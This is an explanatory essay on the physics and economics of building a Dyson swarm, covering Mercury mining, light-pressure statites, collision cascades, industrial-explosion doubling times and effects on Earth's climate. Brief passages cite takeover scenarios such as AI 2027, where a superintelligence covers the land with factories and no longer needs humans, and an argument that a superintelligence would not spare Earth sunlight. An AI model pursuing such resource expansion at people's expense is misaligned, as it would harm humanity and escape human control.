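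Builders could also launch raw rock and refine it in space, so that only the launchers would heat the ground. To reduce that heat further, one proposal in the post has machines throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy, cup-shaped satellite on a low pass catches it at orbital speed. The satellite absorbs the heat of the impact and radiates it away later, at a safe distance. By a rough estimate, about half the energy would go into lifting, but nobody has worked out how big the cup must be to survive the collision or how soon it could make another pass.

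Mercury couldn't absorb the waste heat from its own dismantling. Spread evenly, that heat would warm the planet by nearly 100,000 kelvin, and it wouldn't spread evenly, because heat travels only about 25 metres through silicate rock in ten years. Vaporising Mercury on purpose would be more promising. At 97,000 kelvin, iron atoms move at an average of six kilometres a second, faster than Mercury's escape velocity of 4.3. But this would require an existing swarm, and something would then have to gather up the atoms.

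An online critic raised a separate objection, arguing from thermodynamics that the swarm couldn't concentrate enough power on Mercury. Mirrors can't make an object hotter than the source of the light, since the temperature difference could then run a perpetual motion machine. Mirrors alone could therefore heat Mercury's surface to at most 5,800 kelvin, the temperature of the Sun's surface, which corresponds to about 5 × 10²¹ watts. The last years of the plan need about two hundred times more power.

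Sandberg replied that collectors in space would turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves and beam the energy to receivers on Mercury, rather than reflect sunlight there with mirrors. He is right that this breaks no physical law. Electrical energy isn't heat, so a machine can use it to make a small object hotter than the Sun, as long as the collectors get rid of enough waste heat elsewhere. But the beams would still deliver the same power to the same small planet, so the melting problem remains. Sandberg granted that removing waste heat isn't trivial and might slow down very concentrated mining. He had also come to prefer much lighter collectors, which could be built from just the largest asteroids, without mining Mercury.

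### Collectors that float on sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg got the figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre by dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area of the sphere. It is the mass available for each square metre, not the least a collector could weigh. A bare iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, like the one they describe, weighs about eight grams per square metre. Covering the whole sphere with it would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass, though struts and machinery would add to that.

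Statites have to be lighter still. Light carries momentum, so a mirror of area A at distance r from the Sun feels an outward force of 2LA/(4πr²c), where L is the Sun's power output and c the speed of light. Gravity pulls a mirror of mass m inward with a force of GMm/r². When the two balance, the distance cancels:

m/A = L / (2πGMc) = 1.53 g/m²

A perfect mirror of this weight floats at any distance from the Sun. Office paper is about fifty times heavier.

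A complete bubble at Mercury's distance would then weigh

1.53 × 10⁻³ kg/m² × 4.21 × 10²² m² = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kg

This mass is a five-thousandth of Mercury's and a quarter of the asteroid Vesta's (about 2.6 × 10²⁰ kilograms). At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere is larger and the bubble needs 4.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, which is more than the mass of Vesta but less than half that of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt.

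A reflective film this light seems possible. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) cites a 1979 calculation that aluminium still reflects when it is 15 nanometres thick and weighs 0.04 grams per square metre. On a statite, such a film would leave 97% of the permitted weight for other parts.

A mirror doesn't collect energy, however, and a complete bubble of perfect mirrors would only reflect the light back to the Sun. A black film that absorbs the light gets half the push a mirror does, so to float it must weigh no more than about 0.77 grams per square metre, including the equipment that turns the light into useful power and sends it on. Nobody has built power equipment anywhere near light enough to float. Alternatively, floating mirrors could focus sunlight on heavier power stations in orbit, whose mass would add to the total.

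If engineers could build it, the heat problem would largely go away. At 1,500 kelvin, Mercury could supply the material for the entire bubble in about 16 years, even if half the launched material proved useless. Miners would remove only the top few hundred metres of the planet. Growing from the first square kilometre would take additional time, but the total would again be decades.

Asteroids have a different advantage, which is their weak gravity. A kilogram needs about 66 kilojoules to escape from Vesta, less than a hundredth of the energy it needs on Mercury, so machines there could throw raw rock into space and refine it where there is room for radiators. Sunlight is much weaker in the asteroid belt, so each square metre of panel would supply less power at the start. The belt contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, according to the blog post. That is under 1% of Mercury's mass and far too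 little for the heavy swarm, but enough for more than thirty bubbles.

### Collisions

Once built, an orbiting swarm has to avoid running into itself. Lacki calculates how long it would last if nobody steered it. In the simplest model, the collectors follow random orbits within a shell of radius R and thickness Δr. They cover a fraction F of the sky as seen from the star, and one orbit takes a time t. Each collector can then expect a collision after roughly

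(t / 2πF) × (Δr / R)

This comes to 0.16 years, or about two months, for a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun in a shell as thick as its radius. At Mercury's distance, the same formula gives two weeks.

Debris would break up the swarm much sooner. Lacki assumes that collectors are about as strong as present satellites, rounded up to allow for better materials. On that assumption, they would shatter at impact speeds of around 0.3 kilometres a second, and objects on crossing orbits at the Earth's distance collide at about 30 kilometres a second. The first fragments are too small to destroy a collector, but they blast craters in it, and some of the pieces thrown out are big enough to shatter other collectors. In the simulations, this cascade destroys most of the original collectors in about 2.3 days. At Mercury's distance, Lacki's formula gives about six hours.

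The simulations treat the swarm as a uniform mixture in which everything collides at the same speed and has the same strength, and they ignore the energy that collisions use up. The times are rough, but a tenfold error wouldn't make an abandoned swarm durable. Stronger materials wouldn't either, because Lacki puts the limit for any material made of atoms at about 11 kilometres a second, well below orbital speed.

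Careful arrangement helps more. Two circular orbits of the same size around the same star must cross, so builders would give each belt of collectors its own distance from the Sun and tilt it only slightly relative to its neighbours. Collectors in adjacent belts would then travel almost side by side, and their first collisions would be gentle. But planets gradually disturb the orbits. At the Earth's distance, an orbit only has to become about 1% out of round for collisions to do damage. A planet like Jupiter can stretch a steeply tilted orbit and make it round again in a cycle of about 150,000 years, according to *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026), a shorter paper on what alien structures might leave behind.

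These results apply to swarms that nobody maintains. A working civilisation could steer its collectors to avoid collisions, as satellite operators do now. A full swarm at Mercury's distance would contain 4 × 10¹⁶ collectors of one square kilometre each. If the orbits were random, the controllers would have to prevent about 17 billion collisions every second. Well-chosen orbits would reduce that number enormously, but a long failure of the control system could still destroy the swarm.

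### Can a bubble hold itself in place?

Statites don't orbit, so they avoid most high-speed crossings, but they have difficulty keeping the right position. McInnes, an engineer at the University of Glasgow, examines this by calculating whether the forces on a reflector would bring it back after a small displacement.

Gravity and light pressure do not hold a small mirror in place far from the Sun. Both weaken at the same rate with distance, so if they balance at one distance they balance at every other, and a mirror with a slight outward speed keeps going. Close to the Sun, the mirror's position is unstable because some of the light from the edge of the solar disc strikes it at an angle and pushes less effectively. A uniform mirror much larger than the Sun is also unstable. An ordinary bubble of mirrors would therefore break up without control.

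McInnes finds that a dense cloud of small reflectors behaves differently. A reflector that drifts outwards has more of the cloud between it and the Sun, so it receives less light and gravity pulls it back. One that drifts inwards receives more light, which pushes it out again. If the cloud lets only 37% of the sunlight reach a reflector at Mercury's distance, a displaced reflector swings back and forth about once every 88 days. But a reflector in such dim light must weigh less than 0.6 grams per square metre to float there.

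The idealised model assumes small, perfectly reflecting discs that always face the right way, in a uniform cloud that extends inward to the star. It establishes stability only for small displacements, and it includes nothing to damp the swings, so repeated disturbances could add up. Light scattered within the cloud can also make the outer edge unstable, though McInnes treats this light only as a constant outward push.

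The cloud's own gravity works in the other direction and would be enough to stabilise it if the scattered light had no net effect. But for a bubble as light as the one at Mercury's distance, gravity is almost useless, because a single swing under gravity alone would take around 25,000 years.

A bubble that maintains itself would respond better to changes in the Sun. Lacki estimates that the Sun's slow brightening would blow away an unattended bubble of exactly balanced statites within about 100,000 years. In McInnes's dense cloud, the reflectors would settle a little farther out instead. Lacki calls the floating bubble an elegant solution to the problem of crossing orbits, but warns that worn reflectors or poor alignment could upset the balance.

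McInnes also finds a wide range of stable circular orbits for reflectors in a swarm, with a narrow unstable band where light pressure almost cancels gravity. A reflector in a stable orbit stays close to that orbit but could still hit another reflector. To reduce that risk, McInnes suggests using light pressure to shift the orbits out of the Sun's central plane, so that they lie parallel like a stack of rings.

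### What nobody has demonstrated

Known physics allows both an orbiting swarm and floating reflectors, but it also sets limits that greater intelligence can't remove. A superintelligence might design better launchers, but it couldn't make a surface at 1,500 kelvin radiate faster than the Stefan–Boltzmann law permits, or use sunlight alone to hold up a mirror of two grams per square metre against the Sun's gravity.

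Armstrong and Sandberg think that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury and launch material for a factory in orbit, though it would be very expensive and is unlikely to be tried. Their plan needs a fully automated version that builds more of itself. As evidence that this is possible, they cite living things, which copy themselves from simple materials, and NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory. Nobody has built that factory or any other machine that can turn raw rock into a complete copy of itself. Nor has anyone beamed power between planets or steered even a billion spacecraft at once.

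It is also unknown how the different parts of the project would fit together. Sandberg has said that his main difficulty is deciding how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage, more than the energy or the waste heat. A shortage of one component could leave all the others idle. The 2013 simulation uses the five-year processing time instead of modeling this problem, and Armstrong and Sandberg justify that number only by saying that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit.

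## How fast could the solar system be industrialised?

Suppose a factory and all its suppliers can build a second set of themselves in a year. After two years there will be four sets, and after ten years about a thousand. The time it takes for the number of sets to double is called the doubling time. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Every quick schedule for a Dyson swarm assumes an industrial explosion, including the 31-year estimate for taking Mercury apart.

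### Forty-four doublings

Going from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. If the doubling time stays constant, the growth takes about 44 times that long.

| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| Six years | 264 years |
| Two years | 88 years |
| One year | 44 years |
| Six months | 22 years |
| One month | 3.7 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings, but never less than six weeks | About 9 years |

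The weak assumption is that the doubling time stays the same. It could shrink, because engineers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the total never exceeds six years, however many there are. No physical process can grow without limit in six years, so the doubling time must have a minimum, which the last row of the table sets at six weeks.

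The doubling time could also lengthen. Only about 13 of the 44 doublings could happen on Earth even if industry used all the sunlight that reaches it, and waste heat would stop growth on the ground before then. The other 31 have to happen in space, with different materials and no established suppliers. Most of the growth also comes very late. With yearly doubling, a swarm that is ten years from completion collects less than a thousandth of the Sun's light, so a problem that appears only at large scale could hold up nearly the whole project. The published estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow start from factories on Earth, and at best they cover the first 13 doublings.

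### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that the group calls rough, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Phones and sensors would let an AI watch each worker and give advice in real time, and the same data would help it reorganise whole factories. Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, and rounds the twelvefold result to tenfold.

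The evidence for this is how much productivity already varies between workers and between firms. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying these figures overstates the gain, since top firms do well partly because they have better workers, and some of the gain is counted twice. Doubling the number of people in a factory also doesn't double its output unless there are machines for them to use.

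In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Forethought expects growth to come from a network of factories that make parts for the machines that make other parts, rather than from any single robot copying itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that it could double in about one year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

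One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it could in principle replace all of its capital in about two years. This comparison ignores labour, which accounts for roughly half of production costs, but automated factories could run day and night. Forethought thinks that better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four.

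The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and twice as productively as an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on using existing factories, and rapid growth would require new ones, built in a hurry. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because the robot's price includes human mental work that AI would replace. It has less confidence in this method than in the first.

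Forethought's figures for later acceleration come from experience curves, which show how costs fall as production grows. Across the economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Computer chip costs fell much faster, while in some energy industries production had to double up to ten times. Forethought estimates that the robot stock will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

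The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are generally quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their mass for taking in material. Forethought estimates the maximum speed from how quickly animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. It excludes bacteria, some of which double in hours, because they may be too simple to build anything complicated.

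Flies, however, start with fruit, in which plants have already used sunlight to make sugars and proteins. The flies only have to rearrange these. Machines that start from rock would also have to collect energy and make their own ingredients. The comparison shows that organisms can copy complex structures within days if the ingredients are available, but it does not show that a whole industry could do so.

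### What American factories could do without workers

Forethought's first method treats everything a manufacturer makes as if it could serve as new factory equipment, though some products, such as biscuits, can't. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, deals with this problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) by tracking what each industry needs from every other. He uses input-output tables, which are government records of how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry buys to make a dollar's worth of its product. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries.

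The calculation supposes that machines do all the work and that nobody consumes anything. Let x be the list of what every industry produces in a year. Some of it goes into making other products, some replaces equipment that has worn out, and the rest adds new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The matrix A holds the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the equipment it wears out, and B the capital it needs. The growth rate g has a maximum, which only one mix of industries can sustain. At that rate, the doubling time is ln 2 / g.

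An imaginary economy with a single product makes the equation easier to follow. Say that a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of machinery, and requires 75 cents of capital. That leaves 45 cents to invest, so

g = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year

and the economy doubles in about 14 months.

The real tables give nearly the same answer. Binder adds robots at $30,000 each and enough computing to replace every worker, and allows for poorer ores and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, or in nine months if they never stopped. When people consume part of the output, these times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

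The cost of robots and computers has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Computing is harder to price because estimates of how much it takes to match a human brain range over a factor of ten thousand. Binder uses a figure in the middle. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at today's rate of factory use.

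Shortages of ore don't stop growth either. Copper is among the worst cases. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper instead of today's 0.5%, and mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer. Building up enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter version for general readers, Binder estimates that an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

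These rates all assume an economy that already has the best mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Binder starts the transition when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which he defines as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Total production would then take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

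### Faster methods and the delays that remain

The 2017 methods assume expensive human workers, so they would suit a robot economy poorly. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* looks for better ones among methods that industry has already used. A workplace without humans needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems. Equipment that lasts thirty years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year, because by the end of its life newer machines would outnumber it a billion to one. Old methods also become attractive again when labour costs almost nothing. A steel mill of 1947, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Binder estimates that with these changes the economy would double every four to eight months.

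One of Binder's results casts doubt on Forethought's first stage. In a typical industry, a plant near the top of the range produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder judges that AI could close only about a third of the spread in productivity between plants. The resulting gain would be far smaller than the threefold one Forethought expects from better-run firms. The two figures measure productivity differently, but Binder's is more relevant to how much extra the same factories could produce.

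Delays become more important as growth speeds up. Let k be the amount of new capital that a unit of capital makes each year, and let τ be the time before the new capital starts work. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = k e^(−gτ)

If k is 1, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from about eight months to twelve. If machines become ten times as productive, the doubling time falls to 25 days without the delay, but only to just over three months with it. With the delay, the tenfold improvement therefore makes growth less than four times as fast. In space, where cargo can take months to travel between planets, shortening the supply line would often help more than improving the machines.

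Energy also limits how fast an economy can grow. A power system's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. If that time is T, an economy that relies on the system can't double in less than T ln 2, or about 0.7 T. Binder's series puts the payback time of today's solar farms at nearly 1.6 years, so an economy that ran entirely on them could not double in less than 13 months.

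He then designs a solar power system that does as little as possible beyond reproducing itself. The panels are plastic film with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. They resemble the sheeting that farmers spread over fields, weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last only a year. Machines roll them out on the ground and staple them down. Iron batteries store power for the night by turning rust back into metal, and release it as the iron rusts again. Aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

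In about ten days, this system would generate as much energy as it took to build. If we also count the factories that make it and the time to build them, power supply could double in 16 days at best. Other versions of the design have doubling times between ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport.

These times are limits for one industry, not the whole economy. Binder acknowledges that robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, might take longer to multiply. Nobody has built the system, and one battery catalyst that would have to last a year has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. The design is also suited to Earth, since its batteries need air and its plastic needs carbon from oil, gas or coal. Panels in a suitable orbit would have constant sunlight and wouldn't need batteries, but the builders would have to find carbon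 elsewhere or use another material.

### Possible is not the same as likely

Binder calculates what would follow if machines could do all the necessary work. Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), was posted on an online forum with the comment that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That comment is fair, because input-output tables can't show whether AI will ever replace every worker, or whether anyone would choose to reinvest nearly everything.

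A reader of Part 1 asked who would want all these goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. Others answered that rivals could put unlimited resources into an arms race or into remaking the world to suit an ideology. The reader replied that these were possible but were special cases, not a normal continuation of today's economy. Building a Dyson swarm would require demand to continue through all 44 doublings, long after every person had as much as a billionaire has now. The most plausible sources of such demand are competition and a machine whose goal can use almost unlimited computation.

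Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not to stop it everywhere, because countries compete. A country that allows the robots would become much richer within a few years, and one with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. This argument is weaker if one government or one AI controls the whole world, because it would have no rival and could grow at whatever speed it chose.

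In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and find that these aren't decisive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect less from automation because of what they call weak links. If a product requires many steps, speeding up most of them achieves little while the others remain slow. In their baseline, growth eventually explodes, but AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They call the work very preliminary and warn that the numbers will change.

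Binder answers the weak-link argument with an example. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. He expects the last task to have been automated by then. Twentyfold growth would be astonishing for the economy on Earth, but it is only a little over four doublings, and a swarm needs 44. A single task that still required people would end the expansion almost at the start, so a swarm depends much more on complete automation than an economic boom does.

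Chips may be a different kind of weak link. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suspected that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year would become hard, perhaps by the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger industry could compensate for long waiting times, but said he hadn't examined the chip industry in detail. His tables record how much chip factories spend, which may be a poor guide to how long it takes to copy some of the most complicated machines in the world.

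### Material, experiments and failures

The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh argues against the idea of a quick physical build-out. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence covers much of the land with factories and solar panels and has no further use for humans by 2030. Kaveh accepts that a superintelligence is possible, but he objects that writers treat the physical world as if it were a computer to hack or a chessboard, where the cleverer player always wins. He argues that hauling the material for a machine civilisation around the globe takes a long time, and that no amount of intelligence can copy the world's supply chains overnight.

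Binder's results support Kaveh on the 2030 date. Total production would take several years to double even once, so a machine civilisation on that scale by 2030 would require technology well beyond anything in the input-output tables. They disagree about the longer term. Binder's models include transport delays, which lengthen the doubling time but don't end growth. Kaveh's argument is a good reason to doubt a three-year schedule, but a much weaker reason to doubt one of fifty or a hundred years, which would still be extremely short by historical standards.

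Experiments are harder to include in such models. Forethought notes that some kinds of technical progress require physical equipment for tests and might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun. Simulations can replace some tests, but to find out whether a new bearing survives three years of dust on Mercury, engineers will have to wait three years or trust a shorter test under harsher conditions.

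Rapid copying also spreads mistakes. If the number of machines doubles every month and a hidden flaw breaks each one after six months, only one in 64 will be that old when the first machines fail. The rest will be younger copies with the same flaw. Builders could protect themselves by using several designs and by pausing to see how the early machines age. Both measures slow growth, but a cautious superintelligence might well accept that.

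### What exists in space

Space industry today consists of satellites built on the ground and launched on rockets. The first steps towards moving computation off the Earth are small. In November 2025 Starcloud launched a test satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips in early 2027.

One gigawatt of computing in orbit would need about three square kilometres of solar panels, if the panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. It would also need about one square kilometre of room-temperature radiators, even if they gave off heat on both sides.

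In January 2026 SpaceX proposed something far larger. It asked the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, which it described as a first step towards a Type II civilisation. A few days later, when it announced its purchase of the AI firm xAI, SpaceX said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. That is about half a percent of the world's present energy use.

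Rockets alone could never deliver enough material from Earth for a Dyson swarm. Even the lightest bubble of floating collectors at Mercury's distance would weigh 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms. If factories in space made 99% of it and imported the last 1% from Earth, delivering that 1% at a million tonnes a year would take 640 million years. Importing only a millionth would still take 64,000 years. The factories would have to make almost everything themselves, including their chips, unless the imported parts were extraordinarily light.

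In its announcement, SpaceX also claimed that future factories on the Moon could use an electromagnetic launcher to send 500 to 1,000 terawatts' worth of AI satellites into space every year. The upper figure would mean adding about fifty times the world's present energy use each year. At that constant rate, it would take nearly four billion years to launch enough satellites to collect 1% of the Sun's output. If production doubled every year, it would take about 32 years.

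## What would happen to the Earth?

A swarm could change conditions on the Earth even if its builders never touched the planet. Collectors nearer the Sun than the Earth would block sunlight, while collectors farther out would send heat back inwards. Any factories on the ground would add more heat. A builder who wanted to protect the Earth could avoid most of these effects, but the resources needed would vary enormously with the method.

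### The price of daylight

The Earth has a radius R of 6,371 kilometres and orbits at a distance d of 149.6 million kilometres. Since the Sun shines equally in all directions, the Earth's share of its output is

πR² / 4πd² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, treats this fraction as what a superintelligence would give up by leaving a hole in its swarm for the Earth. Whether a machine would pay even that depends on its goals.

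The fraction is right for the light that lands on the Earth, but a plain hole would cost much more. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the light that reaches any spot on the ground comes from the whole of its disc. For the entire daylit side to see the entire disc, the hole must be wide enough for all of those rays. Suppose the swarm is at Mercury's distance, 38.7% of the way from the Sun to the Earth. The radius of the hole is then

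0.613 × 695,700 km + 0.387 × 6,371 km ≈ 430,000 km

A hole of that size takes up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, so the same fraction of the Sun's output escapes through it. This estimate is not Yudkowsky's, but it needs only geometry. It is 30,000 times his figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because all but one part in 30,000 of the escaping light misses the Earth. If the hole were small enough to let out only his fraction, just a tiny patch of the solar disc would be visible from each place on the ground, and noon would be about thirteen times as bright as a night with a full moon.

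To keep the Moon lit as well, the hole would need a radius of about 580,000 kilometres and would lose 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output. Moonlight might matter to wildlife, since some corals and other animals time their breeding by it.

The hole also has to follow the Earth around the Sun. An orbiting collector at Mercury's distance would drift across it in at most six and a half hours, and could turn edge-on while it crossed. Broken collectors would not turn, so they would dim the Earth's sunlight until somebody removed them. An orbiting swarm can't leave a permanently empty belt, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. Statites could leave such a belt, but 0.7% of the Sun's output would escape through it.

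Other methods would lose less sunlight. The light from the hole spreads over a disc about 2.2 million kilometres in radius by the time it reaches the Earth's distance. Outer collectors could catch nearly all the light that would miss the Earth, which would bring the loss back towards Yudkowsky's figure.

The builders could also close the hole and send artificial daylight instead. In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) outlines a laser array 15 kilometres wide that would reproduce the spectrum of sunlight without its most harmful ultraviolet rays. Mirrors in space would relay the beam so that days and seasons continued as normal. Harry would power the array with fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere, but a swarm could supply the power instead. Even if only a tenth of the energy reached the ground as light, the array would use just 4.5 × 10⁻⁹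 of the Sun's output. But all life on the surface would depend on a machine that somebody could switch off.

### If nobody leaves a hole

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave the Earth dark, but not necessarily cold. The formula in *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026), a study of such structures around small stars, gives a temperature of about 630 kelvin for a sphere at Mercury's distance. The sphere would be too cool to glow visibly, but it would give off the Sun's entire output as waste heat.

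The Earth would therefore receive roughly as much energy as now, but as infrared radiation from a dark region spanning about 45 degrees of the sky. A bare black ball at the Earth's distance would settle at about 5 °C. The real climate is harder to predict, because air and clouds affect infrared differently from sunlight. If the collectors radiated their heat mainly in other directions, or beamed most of their energy away, the Earth would freeze.

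Plants and algae can't live on infrared at these wavelengths. Animals that eat them would starve, and then so would the animals that eat those. Some microbes deep in the rock might hardly be affected. There might be little warning. If the swarm doubled every year and covered the sky evenly, sunlight would go from 1% below normal to nothing in less than seven years.

### Heat from a swarm outside the Earth's orbit

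Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit wouldn't block its sunlight, but they would surround it with warm surfaces. A closed shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be nearly 400 kelvin, much hotter than the Earth. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) explains that this is because the Earth radiates heat from four times the area over which it catches sunlight, while for a shell the two areas are equal.

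Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated what a sphere of solar cells would do to the Earth. A complete sphere outside the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 kelvin, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. That would raise the Earth's average temperature to about 155 °C, well above the 122 °C that the most heat-tolerant known microbe can survive. Small spheres inside the orbit would either be too hot for the solar cells to work well or block too much of the Earth's sunlight.

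Peters therefore proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sky as seen from the Sun and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, nearly 800 billion times the power humanity uses now. The Earth would warm by less than 3 kelvin. In an interview with pv magazine, Peters called a project of this size "absurd and comical" at present, but compared its side effects to climate change.

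The magazine's article concludes that a solar sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would not endanger life on Earth. That is true, at most, of the partial sphere, and even its 3 kelvin of warming would be a serious change for wildlife, especially on top of the warming people have already caused. The paper's abstract is more cautious and says that such structures would require a system to control the planet's temperature.

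The partial sphere also needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The silicon would form a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to an ordinary solar cell. Thinner cells would need much less.

A complete swarm would be safer for the Earth if it were farther from the Sun. At ten times the Earth's distance, a simple heat balance gives about 4 kelvin of warming, but the sphere would have 100 times the area of one at the Earth's distance. Peters's partial sphere would use all the Sun's power after fewer than five doublings, so a builder who kept adding collectors at the same distance would soon exceed what the Earth could tolerate.

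### How much industry can the ground support?

People now release about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases trap nearly seventy times as much, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what would happen if energy use kept growing. If T₀ is the planet's present average temperature, Q the waste heat per square metre, S the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere and A the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, the warming ΔT is

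ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / (1 − A)S)^(1/4) − 1

For the Earth, T₀ is 288 kelvin, S is 1,360 watts per square metre and A is about 0.3. The planet therefore absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre.

Life would be in danger well before industry gave off that much heat. Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6 kelvin might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, because species that could survive the heat would lose others they depend on. Warming of 12 kelvin would make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals. At an average temperature of around 330 kelvin, or 57 °C, water vapour would rise high enough for the planet to start losing its water to space. The table applies their formula to each level.

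| Effect | Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible collapse of ecosystems | 6 K | 20 | 520 | 9.0 | 320 |
| Large regions too hot for mammals | 12 K | 42 | 1,100 | 10.1 | 350 |
| The planet starts to lose its water | 42 K | 170 | 4,400 | 12.1 | 420 |
| Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 54 K | 238 | 6,100 | 12.6 | 440 |

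The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 kelvin and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. If the climate responds to waste heat about as strongly as it does to carbon dioxide, the first level would come after seven or eight doublings instead of nine.

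In an industrial explosion, the oceans would delay some of the damage. The temperatures in the table are those at which the climate eventually settles. Even at the power in the third row, warming the whole ocean by 42 kelvin would take more than eighty years. Land and surface water would warm much sooner, so the delay would give most animals little protection.

Solar power would cause less warming than fusion or fossil fuels, because much of the sunlight would have heated the ground anyway. Perfectly black panels add heat only by absorbing light that the planet used to reflect. If they also turned all the light into useful power, they would add 0.3 joules of heat for each joule of power, according to Balbi and Lingam's equations. Real panels are less efficient, and at 25% efficiency the same assumptions give 1.2 joules of extra heat per joule of electricity. Covering the whole planet with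 black panels would warm it by about 27 kelvin.

But solar-powered industry would run out of land before it overheated the planet. If panels produced an average of 20 watts per square metre of ground, counting nights and cloudy days, they would have to cover two-thirds of Earth's land to supply a hundred times the energy people use now. Energy use would reach that level in less than seven doublings. Wild animals would lose most of their habitat to panels, mines and factories while the waste heat was still fairly modest.

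Builders could offset the waste heat by shading the Earth from some of the sunlight. To cancel 20 watts per square metre, they would have to block about 9% of the sunlight. At 238 watts per square metre they would have to block all of it, which would leave the planet dark but at its present temperature. Moving industry off the planet would be more effective, as long as its power isn't beamed back to the ground, where it would turn into heat when people used it.

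### The Earth as a mine

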